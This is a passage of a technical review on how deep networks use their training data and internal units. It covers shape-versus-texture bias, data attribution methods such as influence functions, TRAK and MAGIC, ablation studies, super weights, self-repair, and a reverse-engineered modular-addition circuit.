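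The two designs can disagree because conflict images test which cue a network follows when shape and texture indicate different classes, while removing a cue tests whether the network can still classify the image without it. For example, a hypothetical network could add 2 points to the class indicated by shape and 3 to the class indicated by texture, then choose the class with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for cat and 3 for elephant, so the network always follows texture and its shape bias is 0%. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues add points to cat, so the network still gets the answer right if either one is removed. Removing cues would therefore suggest that the network depends on neither.

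Removal has a problem of its own. Shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more of the information that identifies an object than light smoothing does, and it also creates false edges. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is

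1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

At equal values of this index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues also changed the alterations, which may have reversed the result instead of the matching. They replaced shuffling with smooth warping and used ordinary blur for texture. Even before any matching, at one typical setting of each, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blur also damages shape, and Burgert and colleagues had chosen their smoothing filter partly because it preserves edges better. Even if two alterations damage hand-designed measurements equally, they may not equally damage the information a network uses.

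The claim that CNNs rely on texture is therefore too vague to be true or false until someone specifies how the images are altered and how strongly. The effect of training is better established. With local shape removed, ResNet-50 kept 27.6% of its accuracy after basic training, while the same architecture kept 61.8% after modern training. When Burgert and colleagues trained it from scratch on other kinds of images, removing colour did the most harm on most of the medical datasets, and the networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended most on texture.

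### Scoring claims about individual examples

Editing a whole dataset shows which kinds of information a network can use, while data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, such as the loss on one test photograph. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) points out that people often judge attribution methods by whether the top-scoring examples look similar to the test image. This is unreliable, because two images can look alike without training on one affecting the network's response to the other.

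The linear datamodelling score (LDS) compares a method's predictions with the results of actual retraining. The tester draws random subsets of the training set and trains networks on each. The method predicts the output for a subset by adding up its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test examples.

Suppose that a method gives four training examples, A to D, scores of 3, 1, −1 and 2 for their effect on a network's confidence in the right answer for one test image. Someone then trains on four subsets, with these invented results:

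| Subset | Predicted output | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 | 4.1 | 2 |
| B, D | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 3 |
| C, D | −1 + 2 = 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. For m subsets the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. As with Kendall's τ, a perfect ranking scores 1. The LDS depends only on the order, so a method can score high even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

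### From influence functions to MAGIC

Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning. The estimated change in the loss on a test example when training example z disappears is

(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

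where n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which z was pulling the weights. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse H⁻¹ converts the loss of that pull into a movement of the weights. The gradient ∇L(test) converts this movement into a change in the test loss.

The estimate's accuracy can be checked on a model with a single weight w, where the loss for each training number y is ½(w − y)². Training on 1, 2 and 6 gives w = 3, their average. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimated change in w from removing 6 is −3/3 = −1. The true change is −1.5, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, the estimate would be 99.9% of the true change. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier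 whose loss has one minimum.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, and their Hessians are far too large to invert exactly. In tests by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10, influence functions had an LDS of only 0.037.

At the other extreme, datamodels estimate the effects from a huge number of training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear formula for each test image that predicts the margin from which training images were present, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. They report training 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight processors, and at that rate the training took about a week.

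The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected margins on new random subsets. They were also accurate for subsets chosen to cause errors. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 selected training images (0.4% of the training set) made networks misclassify the image. Mislabelling 35 selected images had the same effect.

TRAK aims for similar accuracy from far fewer networks. It has five steps:

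1. Approximate the trained network by a function that is linear in the weights, so that each example is represented by its gradient.
2. Compress these gradients, which have one entry per weight, by multiplying them by a random matrix.
3. Apply a known formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

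*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analysed the approximations mathematically. The formula in step 3 adds hardly any error. Step 1 adds a lot, but TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones afterwards, unless step 2 compresses too much. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many of the networks people use.

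Park and colleagues compared the methods by removing a random half of the training data. QNLI is a language task in which BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question. The times are for a single graphics processor.

| Method | CIFAR-10: networks trained | Minutes | LDS | QNLI: networks trained | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
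| Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |

Datamodels can score higher than TRAK if they use many more trained networks. But all these scores are low for methods meant to trace an output to its causes.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) got much higher scores by calculating the influence function exactly. It gives each training example an importance weight of 1, so that the final loss on a test image becomes a function of these importance weights. It then goes back through training from the last step to the first, and at each step calculates how a tiny change in each importance weight would have affected the final loss. The sum over all steps is the metagradient. To predict the loss without some examples, MAGIC subtracts their entries in the metagradient from the original loss. One metagradient therefore gives predictions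 for every possible subset (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change, which the earlier methods got wrong by orders of magnitude.

This test was easier than the one by Park and colleagues because it removed much less data and kept the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed. MAGIC's predictions get worse when 20% of the data is missing, because they extend a straight line from the full dataset and the true response curves away from it. The method also needs a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the importance weights have well-behaved effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to start from a network that has already trained for a few hundred steps,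 but then MAGIC can't account for the data used in those steps.

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes on CIFAR-10. At that rate, all 10,000 test images would take about 104 days on one processor. MAGIC is therefore well suited to explaining a few outputs but, for now, not to explaining accuracy image by image across a whole test set.

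### Why influence estimates miss

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, investigated when the older estimates fail. They began with a network small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when the network used weight decay, and 0.508 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, most of the error came from treating a curved response as straight.

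Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a different diagnosis. They split the mismatch into five parts and found that three of them dominate in neural networks:

- Retraining starts from the original random weights, but an influence function describes a small movement away from the trained weights. In a network with many equally good solutions, the two can end in different places.
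- To make the Hessian invertible, programmers add a term that has the effect of holding the weights near their current values.
- Most networks stop training before their loss reaches its minimum. Some of the change seen after retraining then comes from extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.

The other two parts, the linear approximation and errors in inverting the Hessian, were much smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Calculating it means starting from the trained network and raising the loss on the chosen example while keeping the weights and training-set predictions close to their original values.

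The table gives the correlation of influence estimates with each quantity for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations come from only 20 removed examples per network, so the differences within the first two columns mean little. The contrast with the last column is too large and consistent to be chance.

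Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for explaining performance, because someone who says that certain examples made a network better usually means that the network would be worse if it were retrained from scratch without them.

### Attribution in language models

Retraining a large language model to check an attribution usually takes too much compute to be practical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and validating the attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

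Researchers therefore often examine the top-scoring documents instead. *Under the Influence* (2026) argues that previous evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly verify that these documents have the property that matters. For example, when a model answers a question about a city's founding date, a high-scoring document about that city may contain the date, or it may only mention the city and have a similar style. This is confounding again, because features that tend to occur together in text all raise the score. *Under the Influence* uses pretraining experiments in which researchers can check for the property directly.

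Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on collections of instructions, and tested how well three methods predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC predicted the loss on exam questions with an LDS of 0.97. TRAK and EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions that Grosse and colleagues had used to study large language models, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's success shows that the effects were predictable, so noise doesn't explain why the other two methods failed. Tracing a large model's abilities to its pretraining data would take a far bigger calculation, and this result doesn't show that it can be done.

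Different kinds of method can also give different answers for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one kind may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about whose data mattered.

### What random seeds do to the estimates

Two networks trained on the same data from different seeds can behave differently, and no training example is responsible for that difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues' fifty copies of BERT, with their widely differing error rates, are an extreme case. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the average squared error of any attribution into two parts:

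(prediction − average output over seeds)² + variance of the output over seeds.

A better method can reduce only the first part, so the second limits the score. Suppose the output's standard deviation is three times as large between seeds as between subsets. Even a method that predicts every subset's average perfectly would then have a correlation of only √(1/(1 + 9)) ≈ 0.32 with the results of single training runs. Averaging five networks per subset raises this limit to √(1/(1 + 9/5)) ≈ 0.60, and averaging 100 raises it to about 0.96. Park and colleagues averaged five, so some of the shortfall in their scores may come from noise in the retrained networks rather than from the methods.

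The effect of removing a single example is even harder to measure, because it is usually tiny. If the loss on a test image has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds and removing the example changes it by 0.01, it takes about 200 networks trained with the example and 200 trained without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the retraining results they meant to use as ground truth were noisy.

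Datamodels and TRAK average over many networks, so they describe what a training procedure tends to produce. MAGIC fixes the random seed and describes one network. Its near-perfect scores apply to that network, and a network trained with another seed might respond differently to the removal of the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would also describe the procedure, but would take several times as much computation.

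The experiments on shape and texture have the same problem. The 22% and 81% shape biases each come from one trained network, although a gap that large is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

### Comparing whole datasets

Developers of language models usually need to choose between whole datasets. Released models are poor evidence for this choice, because two models whose training data contain different shares of code, for example, usually also differ in optimizer and architecture. *DataDecide* (2025) avoids this confounding by training models under controlled conditions on 25 text collections, with up to 100 billion tokens of training text. It covers 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and ten benchmarks. It includes small and large models for each collection, so researchers can check whether the collection that looks best at a small size still looks best at a billion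 weights.

Suppose, for example, that small models rank four collections A, B, C, D from best to worst, while large models rank them A, C, B, D. The small models have only B and C in the wrong order, so they are right about five of the six possible pairs, or 83%. The 25 collections in *DataDecide* form 300 pairs.

How often the ranking from small experiments holds depends on the benchmark. For MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam questions, experiments that use fairly little compute can predict which collection is better. The same prediction takes much more compute for HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a plausible ending for a passage. For SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the better collection is hard to predict at every size tested.

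A ranking can reverse for a real reason or by chance. One collection may give a lower loss in small models but improve more slowly with size, so that the two curves cross. Or the collections may be so close that a new seed would swap them even at the largest size, and then no small experiment could reliably predict their order. Repeating the large runs with other seeds would distinguish these cases, but small experiments are meant to avoid large runs. The largest models in *DataDecide* have 1 billion weights, so anyone who applies its rankings to much larger models must assume that no curves cross beyond that size.

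## Experiments that disable units of a trained network

Ablation tests how a trained network uses what it has learned by disabling part of the network and measuring how much worse it performs. Retraining shows what a procedure would produce from other data, but not how the finished network works. Ablation also takes far less compute than retraining, because it needs only another pass over the test examples.

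### What to put in a unit's place

An ablation has three steps:

1. Measure the network's loss or accuracy on a set of examples.
2. Run the same examples again, but replace the output of one unit with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. The later layers do their usual calculations with this value.
3. Compare the two results.

The replacement can be zero, the unit's average output, or the unit's output on another input chosen at random. Researchers call the last of these resample ablation. Suppose a network should output 1 for pictures of beds and −1 for other pictures, with equal numbers of each. One unit outputs 6 for beds and 4 for everything else, and the next layer subtracts 5. As before, the loss is half the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output.

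| Replacement | Unit's value | Network's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 1 or −1, always right | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 13 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 at random | 1 or −1, right half the time | 1 |

All three replacements remove the same information, but zero does far more damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that gives the lowest loss, and prove that no other replacement that ignores the input gives a lower one. Any loss beyond this minimum comes from what they call spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers misleading information. In the example, the best constant is 5, so under zero ablation missing information accounts for 0.5 of the loss and spoofing for the other 12.5. Real networks have no formula for the best constant, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that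 study the insides of networks, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

Setting a unit to its mean activation can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports this for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit may output zero for most images, so the later layers received zero from it far more often than its mean during training.

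### Memorizing networks and selective units

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation to study why some networks generalize and others don't. They reasoned that a network that memorizes its training set has to use more of its capacity, so disabling random units is more likely to remove something it needs. To test this, they trained copies of a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with different shares of random labels. They then disabled more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, because a network can't do better than chance on new random labels.

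Morcos and colleagues found that, as they disabled more units, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. The same happened when they added random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs combinations of units as well as single ones. They call a single unit or a combination of units a direction, and conclude that networks that memorize rely more on single directions.

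They then trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. The five that generalized best lost less accuracy under ablation than the five that generalized worst. However, the networks differed in learning rate as well as random seed, so learning rate may be a confounder, as it was for sharpness. In another set of 192 networks, the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of units removed had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. The area is therefore a promising complexity measure, though like the others it may not reflect a cause of generalization.

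Morcos and colleagues also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Their selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for beds and 2 for the rest has an index of 4/8 = 0.5. An index of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

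The selectivity index hardly predicted how much the test loss rose when Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective units tended to matter less. Depth may explain part of the negative correlation, since units in later layers were more selective and ablating them did less harm. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

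### Damage to one class

Disabling a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Disabling a unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. The overall drop was small because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points, and a few other classes gained slightly.

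In the last convolutional layer, ablating a single unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed, but found that selectivity predicts the largest drop in any one class well. They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

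Selectivity also leaves out how active a unit is. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of units in four image classifiers and found that selectivity combined with average activity predicted the resulting damage better than selectivity alone.

### Training networks without selective units

All these experiments start from a network that learned to work with the units they remove. They can't show whether it needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by controlling selectivity during training. They minimized

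loss = cross-entropy − α · μ_SI.

The cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of 0 gives ordinary training. The experiment used 20 networks at each setting, each trained from a different seed.

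| Network and dataset | Selectivity divided by | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 | about −1 point |

ResNet18 did best at α = −1, where average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

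A network might reduce the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than shift selectivity from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed, which suggests that combinations of units there still separate the classes.

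They conclude that selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The evidence that it is unnecessary is strong for these image classifiers, because networks with very little selectivity performed almost as well. The claim that it can be harmful is less certain, because the extra 2 points may have come from another effect of the penalty. Meta AI (2020), where both researchers worked, reports that lower selectivity made networks more robust to blurred and noisy images but more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

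None of this contradicts the result for the bed unit. A network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but one that has learned to use such a unit may still depend on it.

### Stating explanations so that they can fail

In a position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition. They say researchers find a unit that responds to something recognisable, show a striking picture of it and assume that the unit matters to the network. The picture can also mislead. In one example they cite, a unit responds to random noise, but a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise.

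They recommend testing hypotheses that could turn out to be false, measuring effects instead of inspecting examples, comparing results with a baseline, and checking with human subjects whether an explanation helps people. They show how to strengthen a claim in four steps:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function." No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
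- If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. This could be false, but finding such neurons reveals little about what they do.
- If selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- Ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

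The last version is much better because it specifies which images the network should do worse on and compares two rival explanations. But it still tests necessity by ablation, and Leavitt and Morcos themselves argue that ablation can't show that a network needed to learn selective neurons. A failed prediction would also be hard to interpret, because a second curve detector could make up for the loss of the first.

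*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) applies this approach to units that respond to particular colours. It requires an interpretation to be complete, falsifiable and relevant to what the network does, and it combines evidence from ablating units, showing the network artificial images with controlled colours, sorting natural images, and changing the input. Five units across one convolutional network and two vision transformers met all three criteria. Some responded more strongly to their colours than others did. The result shows that it is possible to understand a single unit rigorously. But five units are a tiny fraction of the units in three networks, and colour is much easier to vary precisely than a concept such as "bedroom", so the result gives little indication of how many units would meet the criteria.

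### Single weights that ruin a language model

Ablation can do extreme damage to large language models. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
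| Original model | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. The weight sits in an early layer and produces an enormous activation that later layers receive almost unchanged. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored this activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

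The activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so it carries hardly any information about the text, and replacing it with its usual value would change very little. Much of the damage that the ablation does through this activation is therefore probably spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, because the ablation removes a constant that the later layers depend on.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found the same collapse in five models when they removed weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Removing weights chosen by size alone from five other models had no measurable effect. They infer that super weights are not universal, but size may be a poor way to find them, as the 7,000 harmless weights in Llama-7B suggest. The measured damage also depends on the test, since perplexity in OLMo-7B rose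 from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

They also trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B. Accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised it to 64%. Weights that are essential to a model are therefore not necessarily good ones to train.

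Whole neurons can be just as critical. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed when noise was added to the input, then disabled them in order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In some of the 21 models they tested, this took only three neurons. When a model with 70 billion weights answered a question about the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% after they disabled the first neuron, 46% after the second and 0.0005% after the third.

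These experiments identify parts that a model can't run without, but they don't explain why one model is better than another. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion weights, although the larger model had a much lower perplexity before any neurons were disabled.

### Redundancy and compensation

The Paris example also shows that redundant parts can mask each other's effects, just as shape and texture can when researchers remove one cue at a time. Someone who disabled only one of the three neurons might conclude that it hardly mattered. Disabling units in groups can reveal the redundancy, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, but even 100 units have 4,950 possible pairs and more than 160,000 possible triples. Nobody can test every group in a large model, so researchers need a good guess about which units to disable together.

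Other parts of a network can also change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between tokens) was ablated, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it did not come from training with units missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined ablations of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer, on text from across the training distribution. Compensation was common, but it was noisy and incomplete, and it varied between heads.

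Disabling a unit can lower the score of the right answer by less than the unit added to it. This effect is called "self-repair", which suggests that a backup switches on when something breaks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation, in which a later unit, called a counterweight, always cancels part of what an early unit adds. Suppose the early unit adds 3 to the score and the counterweight subtracts a third of that, leaving a score of 2. Without the early unit, the counterweight has nothing to oppose and the score is 0. The score has fallen by 2 instead of 3, which looks like a repair, but the counterweight is following the same rule as before.

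To tell a counterweight from a backup, they varied the strength of the ablation. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail. The dose λ is 1 when a unit has its normal value, −1 when it has its value for the partner statement, and 0 halfway between. In the bed example, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and resampling gives 1 or −1. Setting the unit's value to zero is a dose of −5 for a bed picture, which is five times as far from the midpoint as the unit's value ever gets.

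A backup should stay at rest until the signal has weakened enough and then switch on. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is its contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the ablated unit, and γ is negative. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models, each of which had one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of its ability to tell true statements from false ones. They changed those neurons and measured 81 later neurons and other components. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

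This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task and for doses between −1 and 1. The response levels off beyond −1, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

An ablation result is still correct when other units compensate for the removed one. In the example with scores, removing the early unit lowers the score by 2, but it would be a mistake to read that 2 as the unit's direct contribution, which is 3.

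### States the network never met in training

Ablation can also push a network into a state that no real input produces, even when each unit is set to a realistic value. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues describe two units whose joint activity always stays within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks, and all three produced activity that differed from the natural distribution.

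Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for a reason that plays no part in normal operation. Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim being tested. A shift that leaves the final output unchanged can't mislead researchers about that output, but it may still mislead them about what happens in the layers in between.

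Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn which combination of units to replace. It adds a penalty when the altered activity differs from natural examples. In a language model with seven billion weights, this brought the activity closer to normal without making the intervention less accurate. On artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also helped interventions work in situations that weren't used to fit them. They describe the remedy as an initial step because it discourages harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and doesn't guarantee that the harmful ones disappear.

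## How much accuracy reverse-engineered mechanisms account for

Disabling a unit can show that a network depends on it, but not what the unit contributes to the calculation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that contribution. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of what networks compute internally, with the aim of restating it as algorithms that people can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose a role for each part and check the proposal against the network's behavior. If the check fails, they start again.

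Reverse-engineering a network usually produces a circuit, a small set of connected components that carries out one task. A circuit accounts for the network's performance on that task if the network does about as well when only the circuit works normally.

### A network that adds with angles

The clearest success so far is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. This is ordinary addition except that the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 30 gives 17 instead of 130. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on all the others. By examining its weights and activity, they found that it had learned this algorithm:

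1. Turn each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes a·k/113 of a full turn, or w·a with w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. Combine the two angles using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
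4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take 100 + 30 with k = 14. Leaving out complete turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 30 becomes 258.1°. The identity gives

(−0.768)(−0.207) − (0.640)(−0.978) ≈ 0.79,

which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle for 17. The answer 17 therefore scores 1. But 25 scores 0.998, because the eight steps from 17 to 25 turn the angle by 8 × 14 = 112 parts out of 113, almost a full circle. A little noise could easily make the network choose 25. The trained network avoids this by using five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score only 1.40.

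Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained network.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

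Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing among 113 numbers, which gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. Keeping only the five frequencies in its output lowers its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output does slight harm, although both losses are so small that the answers are practically perfect either way. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's output. The account leaves out the other 5%, but that part isn't needed to explain the performance.

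The account also helps to explain when the network learned to generalize. It fitted its training pairs early, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 training steps and then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with and without the five frequencies throughout training. The network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 steps, and the trigonometric mechanism then grew gradually for 8,000 steps while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly only when weight decay removed the memorized solution. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularization showed no such jump. It is rare for a mechanism and retraining experiments to support the same explanation of why one network generalizes and another doesn't, as they do here.

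The five frequencies describe one network, and others can solve the task differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that simple fully connected networks use many more frequencies than transformers, and that changing the hyperparameters can produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how gradient descent arrives at such frequencies from random starting weights.

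### Scoring a circuit

In most networks, the match between an account and the network is much less exact, so researchers need a score. They replace the activity of everything outside the circuit and measure how much performance remains. If L is the loss,

recovered fraction = (L_none − L_circuit) / (L_none − L_model),

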